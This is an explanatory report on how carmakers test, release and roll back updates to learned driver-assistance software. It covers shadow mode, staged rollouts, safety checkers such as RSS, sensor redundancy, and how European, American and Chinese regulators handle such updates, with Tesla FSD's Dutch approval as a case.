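In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new model runs in customers' cars on live sensor data while the old model still drives. The car records what the new model would have done. If 30,000 cars did this and each covered 10,000 miles a year with the system on, they would supply data from about 820,000 miles a day. If the two models disagreed about braking once every 10,000 miles, engineers would have about 82 cases to review each day.

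Running the new model silently while the driver steers exposes it to real roads, worn cameras and weather that nobody thought to simulate. It may also reveal faults in how the model runs on the car's computer. The false braking that Tesla's update caused in 2021 appeared only after a car came out of a low-power mode, so a silent trial in cars that were parked and restarted would have had a fair chance of catching it. A manufacturer that wants to extend its system to fog can also use a silent trial to collect data in fog before anyone depends on the system there.

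A disagreement does not show which model is right. To check, people or a larger network can label the recordings. *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a large network in the cloud to produce labels for retraining a small one in the car. The large network takes 130 milliseconds per image, compared with 5 for the small one, so it is too slow to drive with. It is much better at finding people, with an average precision of 0.45 compared with 0.17, but its labels would still contain many mistakes.

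Comparing the two versions also does not reveal errors that both make. In the example of 100,000 pedestrians, the versions disagree about 1,900, but both miss another 800, who would not appear in a log of disagreements.

The most serious gap in silent running, which stored recordings share, is that it never shows how traffic would have reacted to the new model. If the new model would have pulled out two seconds earlier, the recording from that moment on still follows the old model's driving, and the new model's later outputs are for a situation it would not have been in. The driver never experiences the new behaviour either, so the trial provides no evidence about whether drivers can supervise it.

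### Staged release, stopping rules and rollback

A manufacturer can find out how traffic and drivers respond to an update only by releasing it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests a phased roll-out because the full effect of changing a learned component may be hard to determine in advance. Releasing the update to a small group first limits the harm if it is bad, but the manufacturer also learns less. The table assumes a fleet of 300,000 cars, one crash per 5 million miles and one emergency-braking activation per 50,000 miles.

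| Cars with the update | Miles in a week | Crashes expected | Activations expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.6 million | 0.1 | 12 |
| 30,000 | 5.8 million | 1.2 | 115 |
| 300,000 | 58 million | 12 | 1,150 |

The first stage can catch a frequent and obvious fault. Tesla's 2021 update led to 39 reports from 11,728 cars, and at that rate 3,000 cars would produce about ten. But a week of driving in 3,000 cars provides almost no information about crashes.

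Under a stopping rule, the manufacturer decides in advance which results will halt the release. With 30,000 cars, it could choose to halt the release if there are four or more crashes in the week. If the update left the crash rate unchanged, this rule would halt the release by chance about 3% of the time. If the update tripled the crash rate, the rule would fail to halt the release more than half the time.

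Emergency-braking activations are frequent enough for a tighter rule. The manufacturer could stop if the weekly count falls outside the range from 94 to 136, which would detect a 30% rise more than 80% of the time. The lower bound matters because a drop in activations may mean that the car is no longer detecting pedestrians.

Engineers who look at the data every day need stricter limits. If each daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, four weeks of checks have a 76% chance of at least one, and after several false alarms a team may start to ignore alarms. Dividing the 5% by 28 keeps the total risk at about 5%, but then each day's figures have to be much worse before the release stops.

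Choosing the first cars at random, as suggested earlier for comparing crash rates, also avoids a group made up only of keen volunteers or of cars in one sunny state.

If a rule halts the release, the manufacturer can restore the old version, as Tesla did on some cars in 2021. Rollback brings back the old version's faults, and drivers who had begun to adjust to the new behaviour have to readjust. It also comes too late for some failures. Bombarda and colleagues mention a Jeep update that caused vehicles to lose drive power, and restoring the old software does not help someone whose car has already stopped on a motorway.

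A rollback has to restore a combination of software versions that engineers have tested. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that if a rollback restores only the old perception part of an end-to-end model and leaves the new driving part in place, the result could be far worse than either complete version. Owners who skip updates increase the number of possible combinations. With only two updates for cruise control and three for lane keeping, Bombarda and colleagues had 12 possible configurations, including the original.

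### Reopening only part of the safety case

The test results feed into the safety case, but engineers do not have to rewrite all of it after an update. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that starts from the safety case, a model of the system, the links between the two and a record of the change. It follows the change through the system model and across the links into the safety case, then marks each element "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". A claim marked "recheck" may still hold, but someone has to confirm it.

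Here is how engineers might mark a pedestrian emergency brake after they retrain its detector with more night images:

| Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver the deceleration that the planner requests | Reuse | The update does not touch them |
| The list of hazards is complete | Reuse | The function and its operating conditions are the same |
| The training data cover the operating conditions | Revise | The data have changed |
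| The detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians at night | Recheck | The old test results describe the old weights |
| The planner brakes in time despite the detector's errors | Recheck | The errors have changed |
| Drivers notice when the car misses someone | Recheck | Drivers learned its limits from the old version |

The algorithm can mark claims incorrectly if the links between them are missing or wrong. If nobody recorded that the planner relies on the detector's distance error, for example, the algorithm will mark the planner's claim "reuse". Annable, Askarpour and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems*, try to prevent missing links by modelling the development process itself, so that each result stays linked to the work that produced it. Tools can also flag items that the update did not affect. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving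 Software Product Lines* (2025) notes that this method still needs people to inspect the results and remove false positives.

Assurance 2.0 is a way of writing safety cases that also records "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers at the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, applies it to end-to-end models. The framework splits the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into three parts, covering its requirements, testing and operation after release. It then divides each part by stage of work, and each stage into six factors: people, tools, methods, materials such as datasets, the organisation, and measurement.

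With this structure, engineers who add night images would reopen the claims about datasets and test results, but could leave those about staff training or the choice of simulator closed. They would also have to reconsider any defeater they had dismissed because of the old results. For example, if a test of the old weights had answered the objection that the detector might miss people in work clothes, that objection would be open again.

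Splitting the safety case reduces analysis and paperwork more than it reduces testing. Most of the expensive tests support claims about what the detector and the car do, and engineers must re-establish nearly all of those claims after retraining. They can keep even less with an end-to-end model, because it may have no separate planner whose results still apply.

### What manufacturers disclose about their own tests

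BMW reports that it has sent over-the-air updates to more than 10 million vehicles, according to Bombarda and colleagues. The recall reports discussed earlier contain few details about how manufacturers test such software. Tesla's mentions an overnight test, Hyundai's mentions track tests, and Rivian's does not mention a check for negative flips.

Tesla's evidence for European approval is much more complete, but it lacks collision figures for each software version, so outsiders cannot use it to compare releases. With a regression set that included a group of poor-visibility cases, developers could answer, before a release, much of NHTSA's question about whether less false braking has meant more missed hazards.

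## Can a fixed safety check let the learned part change freely?

Engineers could avoid much of the re-testing after an update if the safety case rested mainly on a part they seldom change. In such a design, a learned component proposes an action and a simpler checker can veto it. Ideally, engineers would test the checker thoroughly once and then retrain the learned component as often as they liked.

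### A checker with a veto

Control engineers call this design Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller whose safety cannot be guaranteed, a simpler controller that is safe, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers developed it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and later used it to update controllers in running systems.

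Manufacturers also like the design because ISO 26262 lets them split a safety requirement between two independent parts, each able to meet it alone, and develop one or both to a lower level. A requirement at ASIL D, the strictest level, can be split into B plus B, C plus A, or D plus QM (ordinary quality management). In the last split, the checker must be developed to ASIL D, while the learned driver needs only QM.

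The checker covers only the hazards its designers wrote it for. If it vetoes paths that lead to a collision ahead, it does nothing about a learned driver that brakes hard on an empty motorway. And even for collisions ahead, the learned driver still matters:

crashes per mile = dangerous proposals per mile × share that the checker passes

Suppose the learned part makes one dangerous proposal per 10,000 miles and the checker passes one in 1,000 of them. The car then crashes once per 10 million miles. An update that triples the dangerous proposals also triples the crashes, even though the checker hasn't changed. The manufacturer therefore has to limit dangerous proposals too. It can measure their rate far sooner than the crash rate because they are much more common.

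The share that passes depends on the check's assumptions. In *Mosaic* (2026), several planners propose paths and a single check covers them all, so engineers can swap planners as long as the check's assumptions hold. The check forecasts that other road users will keep their current velocity. If one car follows another at five metres, both travelling at 30 metres per second, that forecast never includes a collision, so the check would accept the gap.

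### A rule for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes a more cautious assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to proving safety by mileage, which they called unwieldy because any change to the planner would restart the count. In their worst case, the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The smallest safe gap is

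d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- d, the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least the rear car will brake afterwards
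- b_max, the most the front car will brake

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last subtracts the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared, and braking of at least 6 for the rear car and at most 8 for the front car. Then

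d = 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.25 ≈ 39 metres

which the rear car covers in 1.3 seconds.

If the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof uses induction. If the car starts from a safe gap, this response always brings it back to a safe gap, or to a stop, without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap falls below d. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies such distance rules for cars going the same way and for cars approaching each other. The proof holds for any planner, provided that the car obeys the rule, so it still holds after the planner is retrained.

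The required gap varies a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 39 m |
| The front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 50 m |
| The rear car manages only 4 m/s² | 79 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 95 m |

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule assumes at most 8 m/s², a rear car following at exactly 39 metres could hit it at about 42 km/h.

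RSS also lets a car assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Without that assumption, every driver on a motorway would have to leave room for a stopped car hidden from view. In the San Antonio crash, the car ahead of the Ford changed lanes and revealed a stopped Honda. A car that obeyed RSS would have had to brake as soon as the Honda came into view, but it might still have been too close to stop.

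### When the checker sees the wrong road

The checker needs perception software to supply the gap and the speeds. If it relies on the same detector as the learned driver, and the detector misses the car ahead, the checker has no front car to put in the formula and passes the path. It also passes the path if the detector reports a gap of 45 metres when the true gap is 35. Retraining a shared detector therefore changes how well the checker works, even if the checker's own code stays the same.

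One remedy is to give the checker a simpler detector of its own. In Perception Simplex, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe and extend, a classical lidar algorithm looks only for the presence of an obstacle. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres (assumed values), the guarantee at 40 metres covers anything at least 0.6 metres tall. That includes a standing child but not a person lying in the road. The car must also drive slowly enough to stop within the distance that the guarantee covers. Retraining the neural network doesn't affect this detector, but a car that relies on cameras alone cannot use it.

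Another remedy is to keep the learned detector and put a bound on its errors. A perception contract lists, for each true state of the road, the outputs that the detector may give. It has two conditions:

- Conformance: the detector's actual output is always on the list.
- Correctness: the car stays safe whichever output on the list the controller receives.

Engineers can prove mathematically that a system is correct if its learned part meets a contract, then test on data whether it does. After retraining, they could keep the proof and repeat only the test. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to landing an aircraft by camera and flying a drone through gates. They found that the method can also identify conditions, such as a low sun, that might make the system unsafe.

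A moving car has no access to the true state, so it cannot compare that state with the list. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, by Miao, Darir and Mitra, therefore uses the contract in reverse. The software estimates which true states could have produced the detector's output, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. Suppose the detector reports a gap of 45 metres, but the true gap could be anywhere from 36 to 50. The controller acts as if the gap were 36 metres, which is below the 39 metres that RSS requires in the example above.

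The simulation tests covered a combination of cruise control and lane keeping on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three steering controllers, for 54 scenarios in all. The speed controller used the RSS formula in emergencies.

| What the controller received | Safe scenarios, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| True positions from the simulator | 54 |
| Learned perception | 9 |
| Learned perception with the correction | 42 |

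With learned perception alone, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain, although the same controllers were safe when given true positions. The correction prevented these failures in 33 of the scenarios, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish them than with perfect perception.

In the other 12, the true state sometimes lay outside the estimated range. Miao and colleagues had produced the range with a second neural network, trained on data from three hours of simulated driving, and the range contained the true state in 91.2% of test cases. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller and none involved the simplest one, so the choice of controller seems to matter too. This correction is not a fixed check either, because engineers who retrained the detector would have to test the second network against it and probably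 retrain that network too.

### Sensors that fail together

Adding a second sensing channel can make a missed car much less likely. Suppose each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

If 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the channels fail together about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

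Independence would also reduce the testing needed. Showing a rate of one failure in 100 million hours takes 300 million hours without a failure, but showing a rate of one in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 hours per channel. Engineers would then also have to show that the channels are independent. To establish with 95% confidence that the channels share fewer than 1% of their failures, they need 299 failures of one channel during which the other kept working. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes about 3 million hours.

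Neural networks may share far more than 1%. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks to classify simple images, varying the training data, the design and the starting weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60. If two channels each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation r, then

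P(both fail) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each channel fails about once in 10,000 hours and the correlation between their failures is 0.6, both fail together about once in 17,000 hours, so the second channel adds very little. The 0.6 figure comes from small academic datasets and may not hold for rare failures on the road. Simulating different sensors reduced the correlation, but not enough to give the full benefit of independence. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

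Fog scatters the light that cameras and lidar depend on, so it can impair both at once. It affects radar much less, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) points out that water or dirt on a radar's surface can degrade it and that reflections can create ghost objects. Dirty spray from a wet road could cover a camera and a radar at the same time. The paper's toolkit adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings, and engineers could use it to see what a checker does when two sensors degrade together.

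How the software combines the sensors also matters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car that merges camera, radar and lidar into one picture may need all three sensors working, so mud on the camera can spoil the whole picture. If two channels can each support safe driving alone, the car can continue on one when the other fails.

### Who uses such a layer

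According to Mobileye's *Form 10-K* for 2025, RSS constrains the driving decisions of SuperVision, a hands-off Level 2 system that requires the driver to watch the road. By the end of 2025, Mobileye had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems to Zeekr, Polestar and other brands. It also plans to use RSS in Surround ADAS, a motorway system that it had not yet launched.

Mobileye describes one perception subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. It multiplies their chances of missing an object to estimate how often both will miss it, which is valid only if the misses are independent. Mobileye's Level 2 system, SuperVision, has 11 cameras and optional radar, so a customer may get the RSS rule without the second subsystem. Mobileye plans to include both in Chauffeur, which will let drivers take their eyes off the road.

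Chauffeur will also have a more elaborate checker. A Primary system proposes a path, a Guardian checks it, and a Fallback supplies another path if the Guardian rejects the first. Mobileye prefers this to a majority vote because three systems may propose three different paths. The combination fails only if two of the three fail together. If each fails independently with a small probability ε, the probability of this is about 3ε², or 3 in 100 million when ε is 1 in 10,000. Mobileye's theorem assumes independence, so failures with a shared cause would again account for most of the risk.

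NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, pairs an end-to-end model with what NVIDIA calls a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes the second stack as a way to keep the car within safe boundaries and notes that the CLA was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025. That award covers crash protection and emergency functions, so it is little evidence that the second stack would catch the end-to-end model's mistakes. NVIDIA gives no figures for how often the model's outputs are dangerous or how often the second stack fails to block them.

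### When the rule blocks good driving

A learned driver may have good reasons to do something a fixed rule forbids. Suppose the gap in the RSS example shrinks to 25 metres while both cars are still doing 30 metres per second. After the rear car's response time, the rule requires it to brake at 6 metres per second squared for about 0.4 seconds. A learned driver might instead ease off the accelerator and let the gap grow, which would be more comfortable and less alarming for whoever is behind. If the rule forces hard braking often enough, it could cause some of the rear-end crashes it is meant to prevent. Tesla makes a related complaint about regulation, claiming that its network does not fit rule-based requirements.

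Mobileye accepts that a safer driving policy is not always a better one. On a street lined with parked cars, the safest policy would be to crawl along in case a child ran out, which would block traffic. Bansal and colleagues report a similar problem with Perception Simplex, which can slow a car considerably even when the learned part has made no mistake. Its only response to a missed obstacle is a full stop. However, Mobileye argues that end-to-end models can learn people's bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs, and a fixed rule can block those.

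In the newer design by Bansal and colleagues, the checker also sends the learned driver the limits it is enforcing, so the learned driver can propose another action before the checker overrides it. The checker may also use the learned lane detector under certain conditions, but engineers would have to confirm those conditions again whenever they retrained the detector.

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) leaves even more to the learned part. An end-to-end planner proposes 32 paths, and fixed rules delete any that contradict a stated fact, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light. The planner then chooses among the rest. But if the stated facts leave out a pedestrian, the rules won't delete a path for hitting that pedestrian.

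Someone also has to choose the numbers in the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to determine the RSS values, because those values define what each driver may assume about everyone else. If a manufacturer assumed that the front car brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe gap in the example would fall from 39 metres to 20. The proof would still be valid under that assumption, and the manufacturer could change that one number in an over-the-air update.

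## What do regulators require when the software changes?

Regulators differ on whether a manufacturer needs permission to change a number in a following-distance rule or retrain a whole network. European authorities approve a system before sale, and the manufacturer must tell them about later changes to it. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator intervenes afterwards if something proves dangerous. In China, manufacturers must tell the government about an update before owners receive it, and the government tightened its rules in 2025.

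### How Europe approves a Level 2 system

A manufacturer that wants to sell a Level 2 system in Europe normally applies for type approval under UNECE's Regulation 171. The national authority, or a technical service working for it, first audits the manufacturer's design documents, safety analysis and safety management. It then tests the car on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer may add simulation results if it can show the simulator is credible. No set of tests covers every situation, so the regulation also requires the manufacturer to monitor the system once customers are using it.

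The manufacturer must notify the authority "as soon as practical" when it learns of a serious crash in which the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. A crash is serious if somebody needed medical help or an airbag went off. If the system probably helped to cause the crash, the manufacturer must also explain what it will change, and the authority tells its counterparts in other countries about any necessary remedy.

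At least once a year, the manufacturer also reports the number of cars with the system, the distance they drove with it active, the serious crashes, and how often the system switched itself off because of a fault or because it reached its limits. If the system changed significantly during the year, the report must give separate figures for before and after the change. These reports could supply crashes and distance for each software version, which the public crash data lack. But they go to the authority, and the regulation gives no test for whether a retrained network is a significant change.

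### One update, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer of the retrained pedestrian detector from the earlier example wants to send it to cars in Europe. Retraining cut the detector's overall miss rate from 2% to 1.5% but raised its miss rate at night from 4% to 6%.

UN Regulation 156, which covers all software updates, applies first. It requires the manufacturer to run an audited system for managing updates. Before a release, the manufacturer must identify the cars that will receive the software, check that it is compatible with them, determine whether it affects anything an authority has approved, and keep records of all this. The car must reject tampered software and, if an installation fails, return to the old version or enter a safe state. These rules help to get the right software into the right car intact, but they include no test of how many pedestrians the detector misses.

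Regulation 171 also requires an identification number, the R171SWIN, for the software relevant to the approval. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer has to change this number only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two detectors with different weights can therefore share a number. An investigator who reads the number from a crashed car learns which approval applies, but may need the manufacturer's records to find out which network was running.

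The manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification of the "vehicle type", which UNECE defines by essential aspects such as the system's characteristics and design. A new feature clearly counts as a modification. New weights in the same network are harder to classify. The manufacturer can argue that the design is the same, but an engineer who has seen the night results can answer that the system's characteristics have changed. Counting new weights as a modification is better for safety, but each manufacturer that retrains often would then have to send the authority a new file every few weeks.

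Once it has been notified, the authority chooses among several routes:

| The authority's view of the change | Route | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded details have changed, but an appreciable adverse effect is unlikely | Revision | The authority reissues the affected pages |
| The change does no harm to the conditions of approval, but details on the approval notice differ | Extension | The authority numbers the extension and informs other countries |
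| The change affects the conditions of approval | Extension after further tests or checks | The manufacturer waits for the results |
| The system is too different from the approved one | New approval | The manufacturer applies again, repeating as few tests as possible |

If the manufacturer presents only the total, the new detector looks like an improvement, and the authority could reasonably treat it as a revision. Splitting the results by time of day shows that misses at night have risen by half, which is a good reason to ask for further tests. Whether the authority treats the update as a revision or asks for more tests therefore depends heavily on how the manufacturer tested it. The regulation gives no numerical threshold for an "appreciable" adverse effect, and its clause on modifications sets no deadline for the authority's decision.

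### Amendments to the regulation

The rules are also changing quickly. In June 2026, the countries that apply the regulation adopted its 02 series of amendments, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The proposal, UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), covers manoeuvres that the system starts by itself away from motorways and periods when it does not ask the driver to hold the wheel. It also strengthens driver monitoring. A manufacturer needs an extension to get an existing system approved under the newer series.

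In January 2026 the Chinese delegate to the UN working group asked why countries kept amending the regulation, and whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway's delegate raised a similar question. UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records the drafting group chair's reply that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The reply included no evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The working group's chair said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway liked the stricter monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring Level 2 too close to automated driving.

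A smaller proposal would clarify how to test algorithms that do not follow written rules, including machine-learned ones, and how repeatable their results must be. It is a draft supplement to the 01 series, also listed as UNECE's *UN R171* (2026). The working group sent it forward for a vote in November 2026.

### Tesla's case for exemptions

Tesla argued that the network in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which makes it "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". It therefore used Article 39 of the European Union's type-approval law instead of trying to fit FSD entirely within Regulation 171. Article 39 lets a country approve new technology that breaks existing rules if it is at least as safe. According to RDW, the Dutch authority, Ford had already used Article 39 for hands-off motorway driving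 with BlueCruise.

Tesla made five requests:

1. On motorways, FSD may start manoeuvres itself and need not ask drivers to hold the wheel, provided that a camera can monitor them.
2. The same applies on other roads.
3. FSD may start a manoeuvre even if it has detected that the driver is inattentive or has just warned them.
4. FSD may corner harder than the regulation allows.
5. In certain cases, FSD may exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with the traffic.

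All five concern what the car may do, and none follows from how a network computes its path. Engineers can limit a learned driver's speed or cornering with a few lines of ordinary code, much as a fixed checker can veto a path. The regulation also allows some variation, because it words some requirements as things the system "shall aim to" do. Tesla's better argument is that such limits can stop the network from doing something sensible. At 50 km/h, a limit of 3 metres per second squared on sideways acceleration rules out curves with a radius under about 64 metres. A car may need to swerve more sharply than that to avoid hitting someone, but this supports only an exception for emergencies.

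A system that behaves probabilistically can respond differently to nearly identical scenes, so one successful run on a track is little evidence that the next will succeed. Testers can address this by repeating and varying the runs, and the draft supplement on repeatability may help to standardise how they do so.

The third request is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence on distracted drivers. Tesla argues that in North America only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning, but that is still almost 13 million lane changes. Tesla adds that in Europe more than 90% of drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed the line. Those drivers were in its engineering fleet, however, and customers may be less careful.

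For the fifth request, Tesla examined 708 samples of European driving in which FSD exceeded the detected speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. This is fair evidence that FSD keeps pace with other cars, but it doesn't show that keeping pace with speeding traffic is safe for pedestrians.

### The Dutch approval

RDW assessed the system for more than 18 months and carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own. On 10 April 2026 it granted an approval valid only in the Netherlands and increased the reporting frequency from yearly to monthly. RDW first described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it had changed its wording to "at least as safe", a weaker claim that is closer to what Article 39 requires.

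RDW also stressed that the European and American versions of FSD use different software and cannot be compared one to one. This is a reasonable objection to treating an American crash as proof of a fault in Dutch cars, but it applies equally to the North American miles in Tesla's own evidence. Without those miles, Tesla has only the much scarcer European data.

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sent RDW nine questions (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). It asked for evidence of a benefit beyond emergency braking and lane keeping, which European law already requires. It asked how the car responds when the driver is holding a phone, whether RDW had tested the system at night, and how RDW had assessed over-reliance after weeks or months of use. It also asked whether RDW had considered two American investigations, one into FSD's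 performance in poor visibility and the other into traffic violations such as running red lights. ETSC thought FSD went further than even the 02 series would allow.

RDW's June explanation describes tests in busy city traffic and extreme weather but does not address phones in drivers' hands or over-reliance. RDW says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it, which limits what it can publish. Outside experts therefore cannot check whether the 18 months of testing covered the questions ETSC raised.

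### A later version, and a European vote

In November 2026 RDW announced that it had approved changes to the system that Tesla had requested. The most important change cut the maximum margin by which a driver can let the car exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Where the limit is 50 km/h, the highest setting now allows 55 km/h instead of 75. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, this shortens the braking distance from about 43 metres to 23.

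The margin also resets to zero each time the car starts. RDW found that the changes would not harm how the system works or how the car drives, and would have no unexpected effects. It therefore left the approval document unchanged and informed nine other countries that had accepted the approval (凤凰网, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026, a Chinese news article). Tesla could then send the new software to cars over the air.

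This was an easy case because lowering a speed limit restricts what the driver and the software can do, and an assessor can understand the change by reading a description of it. The same update renamed the system in Europe to Tesla Assisted Driving, a name Tesla had adopted after Germany called the old one misleading, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. The case is little evidence of how RDW would judge a retrained driving network, whose effects an assessor cannot determine from a description.

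Other countries may accept the Dutch approval or make their own assessment. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), set out to examine the system's safety in Finnish conditions. By 1 December, drivers could use it in the Netherlands and eleven other EU countries, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). RDW reported then that no relevant incident had required it to intervene. This does not rule out crashes or last-second takeovers by drivers that did not lead RDW to act, and the announcement included no figures for distance driven or takeovers.

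A committee of member states will consider EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026. *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (The Star, 2026) reported a postponement in November. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that France, one of the strongest critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) explains that the national approvals lapse after six months if the proposal fails.

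The system has changed since RDW first approved it. Besides the lower speed margin, it now warns inattentive drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Jakobi also reports a letter in which the European Commission said everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of them on 10 November. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that an unelected committee makes the decision behind closed doors and relies on a single national approval. But pressure from other governments led to stricter limits on speed and driver attention before the vote.

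### The United States: release first, recall later

In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its car meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, does not approve the car before sale. No federal standard specifies how well a Level 2 system must steer or recognise a stopped vehicle. A manufacturer can therefore retrain such a system and send it to every customer without NHTSA's approval, as long as the car still meets existing standards.

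The law also forbids safety defects, which can exist even in a car that meets every standard. NHTSA looks for defects in complaints and in the crash reports that its Standing General Order requires. An investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and may move on to an engineering analysis. A manufacturer that decides its cars have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars free of charge. The repair can be an over-the-air update, so owners may not have to take a recalled car in for service.

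The Autopilot recall of December 2023 followed an investigation of more than two years, but Tesla began sending out the fix at about the time it filed its recall report. NHTSA had opened the investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier incidents. The recall covered about two million cars. Tesla's report accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, although the company did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was new software with more prominent warnings, extra checks when a driver switched on the steering assistance, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

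NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part. On the same day it opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy works. It soon counted 20 crashes involving cars that had already received the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

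Twenty crashes do not show that the update failed, because two million cars would have some crashes under any remedy, and the count did not include the distance driven on Autopilot before and after the change. The complaint about opting in is stronger, because a driver who misuses the system is the least likely to choose a stricter setting. NHTSA's query into the update was still open in late 2025, about a year and a half after it began, although Tesla had taken only days to ship the software.

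NHTSA does not test a remedy before the manufacturer releases it. It directs its resources to problems it learns about through crashes and complaints. This approach works well for a fault like the false braking that Tesla's update caused in 2021, but poorly for the night-time detector, because its new failures to detect pedestrians might never produce a recognisable pattern of complaints.

### China: filing before release

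China requires official approval for new vehicles, and it has extended its control over later software changes. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a notice requiring carmakers to test over-the-air updates adequately and to file them with the authorities before releasing them. The notice also barred carmakers from using an update to conceal a defect that called for a recall. A national standard for software updates, similar in purpose to UN Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

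On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province, and three students died. According to data that Xiaomi published, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its motorway assistance on when the system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier at around 97 km/h. The impact came two to four seconds after the warning. With a one-second reaction and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, a driver needs about 106 metres to stop from 116 km/h. A car at that speed covers 106 metres in 3.3 seconds, so even an attentive driver might have had too little time.

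In April the industry ministry called in dozens of carmakers and suppliers. According to a transcript seen by Reuters, it told them to stop advertising "autonomous" or "smart" driving. It also barred them from testing and improving driver assistance on customers' cars through remote updates without approval. This ended informal public trials in which owners tried out unfinished software.

Under this restriction, a company can no longer count on thousands of volunteers to find the faults that its engineers missed. Tesla's beta programme exposed its volunteers to false braking in 2021, but it kept the fault from reaching other owners. A company can still test with trained drivers, run a new model silently and release an approved version in stages. People in the surrounding traffic had not agreed to take part in the beta programme, so it is reasonable for the burden of proof to fall on the company.

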